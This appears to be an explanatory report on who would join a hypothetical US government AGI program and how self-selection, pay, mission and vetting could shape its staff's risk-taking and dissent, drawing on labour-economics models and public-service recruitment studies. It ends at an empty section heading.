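# Who would work on a government AGI program, and how that would shape its values, risk-taking and dissent

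## What a state AGI program is and whom it would have to recruit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A state AGI program would be a government-directed project to build such a system, with researchers working under government rules on pay, secrecy and vetting. The government might found a new laboratory or form the program out of existing companies. Private companies now do this work, and those that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. A state program would probably have to recruit most of its senior staff from these laboratories.

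An AGI program is a state program if the government directs it. A company that sells its models to an army or lets officials test them before release isn't running a state program, because its own managers still choose what to train next and whom to hire.

As of December 2026 the United States has no such program that the public knows of. There are published plans for one, and the possibility is real enough for companies to mention it to investors: Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reported that Anthropic listed nationalization of its technology among the risks in the filing for its November share sale. But the discussion is still hypothetical. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, worked through how a seizure might go. The Fifth Amendment lets the federal government take private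 property, company stock included, as long as it pays "just compensation". In his simplest case a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, so the government pays $200 million and controls the company. (A secret program is harder to rule out, though several hundred well-known researchers could hardly leave their jobs without anyone noticing.)

That $200 million buys the company's models, patents and computers, but the staff can resign the next day, and some of them have just received cash for their shares. So a government that took over an entire laboratory would still have a recruitment problem.

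### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is much less like a laboratory than its name suggests. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, which houses Tech Force, a program for hiring engineers.

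Financial Express reported that the Force will not operate as an AI research laboratory. The Force has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal role, due around the start of February 2027. It will also examine how the government collects reports of AI incidents such as hacks, and what agencies can do about them under their existing legal powers. The report could recommend a state program, but that would go well beyond the brief described in the press.

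In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will organize the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main point of contact with the Force. This is law enforcement work, so the task force needs prosecutors rather than AI researchers.

### The people who do the work now

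A real program would need people for core frontier work, which means designing and running the training of the largest models, fixing it when it goes wrong, and finding out what the resulting system can do. There seems to be no reliable public count of these people. The best recent figure is for all staff at one company, Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. That total includes lawyers, salespeople and office managers, so Anthropic has fewer researchers than that. The workforce is also new, since at least four in five of these employees joined in the previous 21 months.

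Anthropic's initial public offering in November made it much easier to see what they earn. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the staff's combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or about $44 million per employee. The shares closed their first day at $97.17.

That average hides large differences between employees. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and that 96% of the staff hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, gave a far lower estimate of roughly 2,800 current and former employees with $1 million or more. Its estimate is lower partly because it counted only vested equity (the part an employee already has a right to keep) and assumed a lower price for the company. International Business Times Australia pointed out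 that both estimates come from models, and the filing does not disclose what any individual stands to receive.

Good public figures for researchers' salaries are harder to find, and salary matters less here. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised a job for an administrative business partner at $140,000 to $190,000, plus equity that made up a major part of the package.

All of this describes one company in an exceptional month, so it would be a mistake to generalize from it to the whole field. At SpaceX, which went public in June, about 4,400 of the 22,000 employees, or one in five, are reportedly millionaires.

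It's tempting to conclude that no government could hire anyone from Anthropic. For a researcher with large unvested grants, that's about right. Option holders at the company had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion or so is money that people normally forfeit if they quit. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few employees have left and that staff understand what they would give up by leaving, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported. (He is an outsider who trades in such shares, so this is an informed impression and not a measured quit rate.)

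But employees keep their vested wealth when they leave. Someone who already has $40 million doesn't need a salary and can choose a job for other reasons. So the share sale may have made some of the earliest and most experienced staff easier for a government to hire, if they want the job. Recent senior hires probably have the strongest financial reason to stay, because their large grants have barely started to vest.

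If a government required recruits to sell their shares first, to avoid a conflict of interest, even the rich ones couldn't do it in a week. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic employees may sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many 60.

Nationality matters because a US security clearance ordinarily requires citizenship. A program open only to citizens would exclude foreign researchers, whatever they thought of it. The public numbers on staff nationality are poor. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, Anthropic won approval for 219 beneficiaries of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That total may include people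 who have since left, and it omits permanent residents and holders of other visas, so dividing it by 5,300 would not give a meaningful percentage. Anthropic does think it needs foreign staff. It told investors that tighter immigration rules could hurt its hiring, and Quiroz-Gutierrez also quoted a 2023 letter in which the company complained to the government of a "domestic shortage" of qualified people.

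### What would draw them, and what would put them off

The attractions of a state program, for someone who already has a good job at a frontier laboratory, would be roughly these:

- a mission, such as keeping the country ahead of a rival or keeping the technology under control;
- computing power, if the government pooled more chips than any one company can buy;
- access to secrets, for instance intelligence on how far other countries have got;
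- influence over policy, from inside the room;
- service to the country, which some people value for its own sake.

Against those stand lower pay, secrecy, limits on publishing, vetting, distrust of whichever government is in office, and moral objection to building weapons.

The companies offer some of the same things, so a government that hoped to attract idealists with a noble purpose would be competing with employers such as Anthropic that already have one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Employees who joined before May 17, 2024 can also pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three times as much, according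 to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

AI companies have reasons to vet their staff too. Anthropic warned investors that bad actors might take jobs there under false identities, or that outsiders might pressure its employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A state program would deter people only through the vetting it added beyond what companies do, and the amount it added would depend on how far companies tighten their own checks.

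Distrust of the government in office goes beyond party politics. The administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on certain military uses of its models, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In its filing, the company said its public positions could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Hindustan Times noted that the filing doesn't show that any such action has begun. Still, an employee who has read the company's statement might reasonably hesitate to work for the same administration.

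A deterrent such as secrecy changes the mix of views in a workforce only if the people who mind it least also tend to hold different views from the rest. They might, for example, fear China more or care less about open science. If every researcher disliked secrecy equally, it would shrink the pool of applicants but leave the mix of views the same.

### Four kinds of recruit

Four guesses about who would join a government AGI program, and why, seem worth testing. No staff survey supports them, because the program doesn't exist.

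- Security hawks think a rival state reaching AGI first is the main danger, and they accept more technical risk to prevent it. Clayton gave the first half of this argument when he took over the Force. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark that Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) carried. He didn't endorse the second half. His claim was that being first would put the country in a better position to deal with the risks.
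- Patriots want to serve and have no fixed view on how fast the program should go. They would presumably take their cue on speed from whoever ran it.
- Safety idealists join mainly to make the program's systems safer. Their natural worry is that they will lend the project respectability and change nothing, so they have a reason to leave early if nobody listens.
- People with weak outside options take the job because the best alternative isn't very good. They might be junior researchers, or people whom the frontier laboratories turned down. Their views on AI could be anything.

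One person can easily belong to several of these groups. An engineer who wants the United States to reach AGI first because she thinks a Chinese laboratory would take less care is both a hawk and a safety idealist. If her family also has a tradition of military service and her employer has just cut her team, she fits all four. A questionnaire about her motives wouldn't reveal much, because her decisions would depend on which motive prevails when they conflict, for example when a model fails a safety test in the same week that intelligence agencies report a rival close behind.

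### Four ways a workforce gets its character

If a state AGI program existed and a survey found that nearly all its staff were hawks, at least four processes could have contributed to that result. In sorting (or self-selection), people choose whether to apply for a job, accept it or stay in it. In screening, the employer chooses among applicants, including through security vetting. In socialization, working in the program changes people's values or habits. In attrition, departures change the make-up of the workforce. These include dismissals as well as people choosing to leave, which is also a form of sorting.

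Some invented numbers show how these add up. Start with 1,000 qualified researchers, 200 of them hawks.

| Stage | Hawks | Others | Hawks' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Sorting: who applies | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Screening: who passes vetting | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Attrition: who is still there after two years | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Socialization: five of the others change their minds | 55 | 5 | 92% |

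In this example, self-selection has the largest effect, but it brings the program only to 60%. Vetting rules, resignations and persuasion on the job account for the rest, and a more attractive job offer would fix none of those. To tell these processes apart, a researcher would need to compare applicants with the pool they came from and then follow the same people over time, because a single survey of current staff can't distinguish them.

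The balance also depends on how the program begins. A new laboratory has no staff at first, so sorting and screening come first. A nationalized company begins with its existing staff, including people who would never have applied to a government project, and most of the early change would come from people quitting or failing to get a clearance.

Who the program recruits matters because it might affect culture, risk-taking and dissent. Culture is the habits and assumptions that staff share, especially about what counts as doing the job well. Risk-taking is how much technical danger they accept to go faster, for example by training the next model before they understand why the last one misbehaved. Dissent is whether staff can object to a decision and get a hearing.

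The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for dissent. A dissatisfied member of an organization can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could easily leave, so a researcher with $40 million and a standing offer from a frontier laboratory can keep objecting in a way that one with no other offers mostly can't. But someone who resigns over one decision won't be there to argue about the next, and in a classified program, secrecy law could prevent them from explaining their reasons in public.

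## How pay, mission and restrictions decide who accepts

Economists who study how people choose between jobs usually start from a 1951 paper by the British economist A. D. Roy. Roy imagined a village in which everyone could either hunt rabbits or catch trout. Each villager does whichever pays him better, so the fishermen aren't a random sample of the village. Williams (2015), in *Self-selection*, lecture notes for an MIT course, applied this reasoning to immigration and health care. The same reasoning applies easily to a researcher with offers from a company and a government. Because people sort themselves this way, Hotz (2011), in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, warned against treating a correlation as a cause.

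### The rule for accepting

Roy's villagers care only about income. In 2005 the economists Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled workers who also care about their employer's mission, such as doctors, teachers and soldiers. These workers benefit from a project's success as well as from their pay, and they benefit more from that success if the employer's idea of the mission matches their own.

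Combining the two ideas gives a simple rule. A researcher accepts the state job when:

*non-pay value of the state job > pay at the company − pay in the state job*

The non-pay value of a government job is how much more a candidate would like it than a company job if both paid the same, measured in dollars a year. A mission she believes in raises this value. A ban on publishing or intrusive vetting lowers it, and for many people it would be negative. If a company pays her $1 million a year and the government offers $200,000, she accepts the government job only if its non-pay value to her is more than $800,000.

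### A pool of 1,000 researchers

The numbers in this example are invented. The pool has 100 hawks, 250 patriots, 150 safety idealists and 500 researchers who are indifferent to the program's purpose. Of the indifferent researchers, 100 have weak outside options and earn $300,000 a year. Everyone else in the pool earns $1 million. Within each group, non-pay values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $300,000, so about two-thirds of the group are within $300,000 of the group's average.

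| Group | In the pool | Average non-pay value | Accept at state pay of $200,000 | Accept at $700,000 | Accept at $700,000 without a safety mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hawks | 100 | +$500,000 | 16 | 75 | 75 |
| Patriots | 250 | +$200,000 | 6 | 92 | 92 |
| Safety idealists | 150 | +$200,000, or −$100,000 without the mandate | 3 | 55 | 14 |
| Indifferent | 400 | −$100,000 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
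| Indifferent, weak outside option | 100 | −$100,000 | 25 | 84 | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 51 | 342 | 301 |

At $200,000 the program gets 51 people, and half of them are researchers with weak outside options. Researchers in that group slightly dislike the job on average, but they give up only $100,000 in pay to take it. Hawks are 10% of the pool but 31% of the staff. A hawk accepts if the value she places on the job apart from pay is at least one standard deviation above the average for hawks, and about 16 in 100 hawks meet that threshold. A patriot or an idealist has to be at least two standard deviations above their group's average, and only about 2 in 100 are. Because few people are that far out on a bell curve, a $300,000 difference between the group averages makes hawks seven times as likely to join.

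Raising state pay to $700,000 brings in more of every group, but the groups that were furthest from accepting grow fastest. The number of hawks rises nearly fivefold and the number of patriots about sixteenfold. The ratio of hawks to idealists falls from about five to one to about four to three. The salary bill rises from about $10 million to about $240 million. The 36 indifferent researchers who now accept still take a pay cut of $300,000, so they come for something else they like about the job. Only researchers with weak outside options get a raise.

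Suppose the government then drops the safety mandate, and the average idealist goes from liking the job to mildly disliking it. The number of idealists falls from 55 to 14. Hawks now outnumber them by more than five to one, which is slightly more lopsided than at the low salary. A manager who watched only headcount might think little of the change, because the total falls by just 12%. To get the 55 idealists back with money alone, the government would have to pay the full $1 million. That salary would also attract so many other people that idealists would make up less than 10% of the staff, compared with 16% before the government dropped the mandate.

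A restriction works like a pay cut. In this example, even a rule that everyone dislikes equally shrinks the staff and slightly changes its mix of views. Suppose a publishing ban bothers every researcher as much as losing $100,000 a year. At state pay of $700,000, the staff shrinks from 342 to about 258 and the hawks' share rises from 22% to 24%, because most hawks would still accept the job, while many patriots and idealists were already close to refusing. The shift would be much larger if idealists disliked the ban more than hawks did.

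### Which assumptions matter

The high average value that hawks place on the job matters most. If they valued it no more than patriots do, the two groups would join at the same rate. Nobody has measured these averages for AI researchers.

The spread matters nearly as much. If the standard deviation is $500,000 instead of $300,000, about 122 people accept at the low salary instead of 51, and the hawks' share falls from 31% to 22%. The exact shape of the curve matters less, within limits. Honore and Heckman (1990) proved in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* that most of the main results of Roy's original model survive if differences in skill are log concave, which roughly means that their distribution has a single peak and tails that thin out quickly, as a bell curve does. A few people with extreme devotion to the mission could break the pattern.

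The example also gives everyone with a good outside option the same salary, even though Roy was writing about differences in skill. Government pay scales tend to be flat. A star researcher who earns $3 million at a company would give up $2.3 million to take the same $700,000 government salary as everyone else, and practically nobody, even among hawks, values the non-pay side of the job that much. So a flat scale would filter out the best-paid people, whatever they believed about China or safety.

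Wealth has the opposite effect. Suppose a dollar matters a quarter as much to researchers who are already rich from company shares, so their non-pay values are four times as large in dollars. Then about 84% of hawks, half of patriots and idealists, and 16% of the indifferent would accept even at $200,000. This applies only to people whose grants have mostly vested. A program that recruited mainly from the newly rich could pay a civil servant's salary and still have a fairly mixed staff.

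The rule covers only the researcher's decision. It assumes that the state makes everyone an offer and that everyone who accepts passes vetting.

### What a mission does after people join

In Besley and Ghatak's model, the employer can't observe effort, so it pays the worker a bonus if the project succeeds. Her effort, which is also the probability of success, equals the bonus plus the value she places on success. When the employer values success more than she does and her alternatives to the job are poor, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between their two values.

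Suppose an employer values a project's success at 0.5. A worker who shares the mission and values success at 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.1 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who would prefer a different mission and values success at only 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 30% of the time. Across organizations with a mission, larger bonuses go with less effort because employers pay larger bonuses to staff who care less about the mission. A state program therefore has a practical reason, apart from ideology, to hire people who already agree with its purpose.

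A strong private market weakens this advantage. When companies compete for scarce workers, as the frontier laboratories do for researchers, a mission-driven employer has to offer its staff what they could get elsewhere, minus a discount for their motivation.

Elections create a problem that companies don't have. As Besley and Ghatak pointed out, voters can replace the person who sets a public agency's mission while its staff stay the same. Morale and output then suffer until people who like the new mission replace those who liked the old one. They suggested that an agency might work better if its staff changed with the government.

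A safety idealist would probably consider whether the program's mandate will last before joining. In the invented pool, suppose idealists expect an even chance that the next administration will drop the safety mandate, and that they couldn't easily leave if it did. Their average non-pay value falls from $200,000 to $50,000, and at state pay of $700,000 about 30 of them accept, down from 55. The program loses nearly half of its idealists while the mandate is still in force. Besley and Ghatak saw a board of trustees as a useful way for nonprofits with the same problem to safeguard their mission. A state program might get similar protection by putting its mandate in statute, though a legislature can repeal a statute more easily than most trustees can rewrite a charity's purpose.

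They also worked out a case in which the employer can commit to a compromise mission. If employer and worker lose equally by moving away from the mission each prefers, the employer does best with a mission halfway between the two. The worker tries harder, and the employer saves on bonuses. A government that mainly wanted speed might therefore get more out of safety idealists by committing to real safety work. The calculation involves only one worker, though. In a mixed staff, a compromise that pleased the idealists could make some of the hawks less enthusiastic.

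In the same model, one reason agencies resist change is that motivated staff put in less effort when their organization adopts something they dislike. Managers may therefore reject a change that looks worthwhile on paper. Safety idealists on the staff would slow a manager who wanted to skip a round of tests, just as hawks would slow one who wanted to add a round.

### Selection on beliefs

Besides wanting different things, researchers disagree about how dangerous the work is, and those who expect a catastrophe have a reason to stay away.

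Suppose researchers' estimates of the chance that the program causes a catastrophe follow a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If only people whose estimate is below 8% join, the program recruits from about a third of the pool, and its staff put the risk at 4.7% on average. (The bell curve includes a few impossible estimates below zero, and excluding them raises the staff average to 5.1%.) Selection alone makes the staff's average estimate about half the pool's, without anyone changing their mind or suppressing a report.

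People with very high estimates of the risk might join too, hoping to prevent the disaster. If everyone above 15% also joins, the staff average returns to about 8.7%, not far from the pool's 10%. But that average is misleading, because about two-thirds of the staff think the risk is around 5% and the other third think it is around 18%. The program employs nobody between 8% and 15%, a range that includes half the pool. A staff vote on whether the risk was below 10% would pass by about two to one. If the worried third left, the average would drop back to 4.7%.

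People may not act on such estimates when they choose where to work. Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, described meeting a senior person at a well-known AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, they answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This is one anonymous conversation at a party, but Nielsen wrote that he'd had milder versions of it several times. If many researchers are like this, high pay would bring in people with every level of worry about AI, and they might not do much about that worry once they arrived.

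Choice can also produce optimists in a subtler way. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) models people who reason correctly but have different prior beliefs. Each person picks the action he thinks is most likely to succeed, so he tends to pick one whose chances he has overestimated.

In a simple example with invented numbers, three projects each have a 50% chance of success. Researchers judge each project separately, and half of them give it a 30% chance while the other half give it 70%, so their errors cancel out on average. Each researcher joins the project that looks best to her, and seven times out of eight she rates at least one of the three at 70%. On average, researchers give their own project a 65% chance and the other two 42.5% each.

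In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker gets the extra benefit from the mission only if the project succeeds, and everyone agrees on the odds of success. If people disagree about the odds, the mission is worth most to those who are surest the program will work, so they will accept the largest pay cuts to join it.

Van den Steen found that the same mechanism leads people to credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside causes. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), he argued that these biases hinder learning. Staff in an AGI program might honestly blame a failed safety test on the test's design and credit a passed one to their good engineering. A researcher who had turned the job down would probably interpret the same results differently.

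But the mechanism applies to anyone who chooses a job, including the staff of frontier laboratories. A state program's staff would be more optimistic than a company's only if researchers disagreed more about the program's prospects than about the company's, or if joining the program took more conviction. Low pay and secrecy would tend to increase the conviction needed to join.

### How a staff narrows over time

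Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010) argues that agreement within an organization can come from both sorting and shared experience. If performance depends on good decisions, people want colleagues who will make what they regard as the right ones, which usually means colleagues who agree with them. Managers hire and applicants choose employers with this in mind. People who work together then see the same results and draw similar lessons from them.

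The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a similar cycle in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People are drawn to organizations that seem to suit them, the organization picks those who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. He expected this to make organizations more uniform, and he worried that they would then adapt badly when their surroundings changed.

Each year's staff affects who applies the next year. Suppose a program has 100 staff, of whom 60 are hawks, and every year 10% of the hawks and 30% of the others leave. If hawks always make up 60% of the replacements, their share reaches about 76% after five years and levels off near 82%. If the replacements resemble the current staff each year, the share reaches 81% after five years and keeps climbing toward 100%. A program could counter this by recruiting more non-hawks, but they would still have to stay.

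Later tests support part of Schneider's theory. In 1998 he and three colleagues compared the personality-test results of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations, and found that managers in the same organization resembled one another more than chance would explain. Giberson, Resick and Dickson (2005) found similarity in values as well as personality in a study of 32 organizations. But data from a single point in time can't show that an organization grew more uniform, and people in one industry or town may resemble each other before any employer has chosen them. Similar personalities also don't imply similar opinions about AI risk, since two equally cautious people can disagree about whether it's safer to slow down or to build AGI before a rival does.

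A uniform staff would have some advantages. In *Culture Clash* (2010), Van den Steen modeled the effects of shared beliefs within a firm. Managers delegate more and monitor less when they expect subordinates to decide as they would, and people communicate more and coordinate faster. All of this would be useful to a secret program in a hurry. Trust could help with safety too, since an engineer is more likely to report her own mistake to a manager who shares her aims. The drawback in his model is that people who agree experiment less and collect less information, because they're already confident of the answer. This is a serious problem when they're building a system nobody has built before. Van den Steen mainly studied mergers between firms that each had uniform beliefs but differed from each other, and a government that combined two frontier laboratories might face the same culture clash.

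Even the agreement that outsiders observe can be partly a show. Li and Van den Steen's draft paper *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (2019) models how shared beliefs give rise to social norms that people may enforce against their own views. Norms can then come to differ from what members think, and in the model such norms are more likely in attractive organizations. A state program with more computing power than anyone else might well be attractive in this sense, so staff who privately wanted a delay could end up scolding each other for asking for one.

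### Leaving and objecting

Uniformity matters most when something goes wrong, because the program then depends on somebody objecting. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) asked how organizations find out that they are getting worse. He worried, among other things, that exit removes the people who would have complained most effectively. In a standard example, described in a Washington Monthly essay, private schools drew off the parents who would otherwise have pushed hardest for public schools to improve.

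The people in charge may not mind if objectors leave. Hirschman wrote that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to offer some exit to "those whose voice might be uncomfortable". Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, similarly wrote that many bureaucrats would be glad to see the most troublesome people go. A director who wanted fewer arguments about safety could help objectors leave by writing them good references. Levine added that a count of departures doesn't show why people left or what would have kept them.

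Still, Hirschman accepted that a person who can leave is hard to ignore, and he used loyalty to connect exit and voice. An essay in Policy Options summarized his view that loyalty delays departure, which gives the organization time to respond, while the possibility of leaving gives complaints more force. So the most useful objector is someone who could easily leave but has stayed.

Some later writers went further and concluded that people have power only if they can leave easily. Schoppa disagreed in *Taking Voice Seriously*. He argued that limits on exit encourage collective action, because people who can't easily leave have a reason to organize, and that their complaints convey information as well as dissatisfaction. On this view, staff with nowhere else to go might argue more loudly inside a government program than staff who could easily move to OpenAI.

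In the invented pool, the number of idealists who leave when the mission changes depends heavily on what companies would pay them. Suppose the government drops the safety mandate after two years, which lowers the value of the job by $300,000 for each of the 55 idealists who joined at $700,000. If companies would still pay them $1 million, 41 leave and 14 stay. If two years of secret work have cut their outside offers to $600,000, because they have no publications to show, all 55 stay. In the second case, the program has about four times as many unhappy idealists, but their managers may know that none of them would gain by leaving.

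Neither staff could easily give its objections weight by threatening to resign. The 14 have already turned down $1 million in order to stay, so a threat from one of them is believable only if the next decision is bad enough to change her mind. The 55 can't credibly threaten to leave, but they could sign a letter together or work slowly. A program that wanted objections to carry weight could try to keep its staff employable elsewhere, for example by clearing some of their work for publication, but it would then lose more of them whenever it ignored their objections.

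## What recruitment studies found about people who enter public service

Nobody has tried to hire for a state AGI program, so the pool of 1,000 researchers is hypothetical. But economists have studied who applies for ordinary government jobs, sometimes by randomly varying the salary or the advertisement, and psychologists have followed young men from before they joined the army until after they left. They mostly studied job seekers in poor districts, students, teachers, clerks and police applicants.

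### Whether better terms drive out motivated applicants

Governments often worry that good pay attracts people who care only about pay. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) tested this in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, using a Mexican recruitment drive for public jobs in municipalities. A lottery decided whether each recruitment site advertised 5,000 pesos a month or 3,750. The sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

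The higher salary attracted more able applicants, as measured by IQ and personality tests, and they were no less inclined toward public work. People who got an offer were also more likely to accept it. Dal Bó and his colleagues estimated a labor supply elasticity of about 2, meaning 1% more pay brings in about 2% more workers. The invented pool implies an elasticity of about 1.5, since raising pay from $200,000 to $700,000 increased the staff from 51 people to 342, but the similarity is a coincidence and doesn't confirm their estimate. Candidates often turned down jobs that were far away or in municipalities with worse conditions, though the higher salary partly made up for this. A government that wanted to put its laboratory on a remote, secure site might have to pay extra for the same reason.

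The Mexican result is mainly relevant to patriots and people with weak outside options. Higher pay attracted candidates with better alternatives and didn't put off those who wanted to serve. The evidence on motives comes from questionnaires that people filled in while applying for a job, so they all had a reason to sound public-spirited. But that reason was the same at both salaries, so it probably doesn't explain how the two groups compared.

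Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied the message instead of the salary. In 2010 Zambia's health ministry set out to hire two community health assistants for each of 167 rural communities in 48 districts. In half the districts, recruitment posters read "gain skills and boost your career" and listed higher posts that recruits could rise to, such as nurse. In the other half, they read "Want to serve your community?" The ministry's director of human resources worried that recruits who saw themselves as civil servants might lose their connection to the community.

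After hiring, everyone trained together for a year and received the same information about careers, so any later difference in performance had to come from who applied. To check that recruits came to see the job similarly, the researchers had each recruit divide 50 beans among cards naming its possible benefits. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did. Twenty-two months later, the two groups gave much the same answers.

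The director was right that applicants who answered the career posters were, on average, more talented but cared less about helping others. But the selection panels hired mostly on talent, and the most talented applicants cared equally about helping others in both sets of districts. The recruits from the career districts then did better work, making 29% more household visits and holding twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

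Ashraf and her colleagues explained this with a model in which abler people have better alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that the job is worth $300 a month to everyone, plus anything from $0 to $1,000 depending on how much a person cares about helping. Someone who could earn $1,000 elsewhere applies only if she values helping at more than $700, so applicants at her level value it at $850 on average. If career prospects raise the job's basic value to $500, the cutoff falls to $500 and the average to $750. Applicants at any given level of talent therefore care less about helping on average. But better prospects also attract people who could earn up to $1,500 elsewhere, rather than $1,300, and the ablest of them still have to value helping at the full $1,000 to apply.

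When a job offers better terms, a panel that hires the best applicants gets both talent and devotion, while one that picks at random loses some devotion. The effect of better terms on a state AGI program therefore depends on how selective it is. If it needed 50 people and took the 50 best, higher pay might reduce motivation only a little. If it had to hire 1,000 engineers in six months, it would have to take many who were attracted by the money.

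The model includes only one kind of devotion, however. A star researcher who gave up a fortune for a government job would presumably care deeply about its mission, but she might see that mission as beating China or as preventing an accident. The Zambian result is relevant to hawks, patriots and idealists, but it can't predict which of them would join.

The prospect of higher earnings can discourage prosocial candidates from applying, as it did in Deserranno's study of a job at a nongovernmental organization that combined health promotion with selling goods. Ashraf and her colleagues contrasted that result with their own. Health promoters in Deserranno's study who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. A safety idealist who joined a government AGI program for its mandate might likewise leave if the mandate turned out to have little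 effect in practice. In Zambia, hardly anyone quit over a broken promise, even though few recruits advanced. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for higher-level professional training, and three had been accepted.

In 2021, the anthropologist James Wintrup used the Zambian trial as an example of how randomized trials can do harm. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that his critique was based on misunderstandings. The dispute was more about the method and its ethics than about which applicants the posters attracted.

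### Why honest people apply in Denmark and not in India

How accurately a program's staff report bad test results depends partly on their honesty. Economists have measured honesty among likely government recruits, and the results differ sharply between countries.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked several hundred university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody can prove that a student lied about a particular roll, but a student who reports an average of 5.5 has almost certainly cheated. Students who cheated were more likely to want a government job, by 6.3 percent in the working paper, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013).

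Hanna and Wang also tested government nurses to find out whether behavior in a dice game predicts behavior at work. Nurses who claimed more points than the median were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent from their jobs. Among students, those who behaved more generously were less likely to want government jobs. Screening applicants for ability wouldn't have made the recruits more honest on average.

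*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test in Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world. The researchers invited 3,000 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to an online survey. Students won money by guessing dice rolls, but they saw each roll before reporting their guess, so they could cheat. Around 15% barely cheated, and about 20% cheated almost every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest.

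The same kind of test gave opposite results in India and Denmark. Pay is one possible reason. Indian government jobs tend to pay better than comparable private ones, which would make them attractive to people who want money. Danish public jobs pay less than private ones, and Barfort and colleagues found that students who cared most about wages cheated more and were less interested in public service. When they asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. This is the opposite of the reassuring result from Mexico, but the Mexican study measured motivation, not cheating, and the Danish students were only imagining the salaries.

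But pay doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In Denmark, two simple measures of generosity and interest in money accounted for only about 30% of the link between honesty and career plans. Reputation is a second possible reason. An agency known to be corrupt may attract people willing to take bribes and put off honest people, who expect to be miserable there. An agency known to be clean would have the opposite effect on both groups. Neither study tested this directly, and a comparison of two countries can't separate reputation from their other differences. A study of Indonesian students, which Barfort and colleagues cite, found no link between bribery in a game and interest in government work.

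A program's reputation can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose 80 researchers will join a state AGI program whatever happens, and 40 safety idealists will join only if they expect at least a quarter of the staff to share their concerns. If the idealists expect each other to join, all 40 do, and they make up a third of the staff. If they expect each other to stay away, none of them join. Either expectation would prove correct, even with the same salary, mandate and director. The first few well-known people to accept or refuse could therefore strongly affect later applications, and the program might find it hard to change its reputation afterward by rewriting its job advertisements.

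Even in Denmark, self-selection into public service didn't remove the need for checks. From 2015, Danish authorities indicted public employees for taking gifts from Atea, an IT company that wanted an advantage in bidding for contracts. Courts convicted more than ten higher-level employees over trips and discounts worth between $1,000 and $50,000.

### Career risk and technical risk

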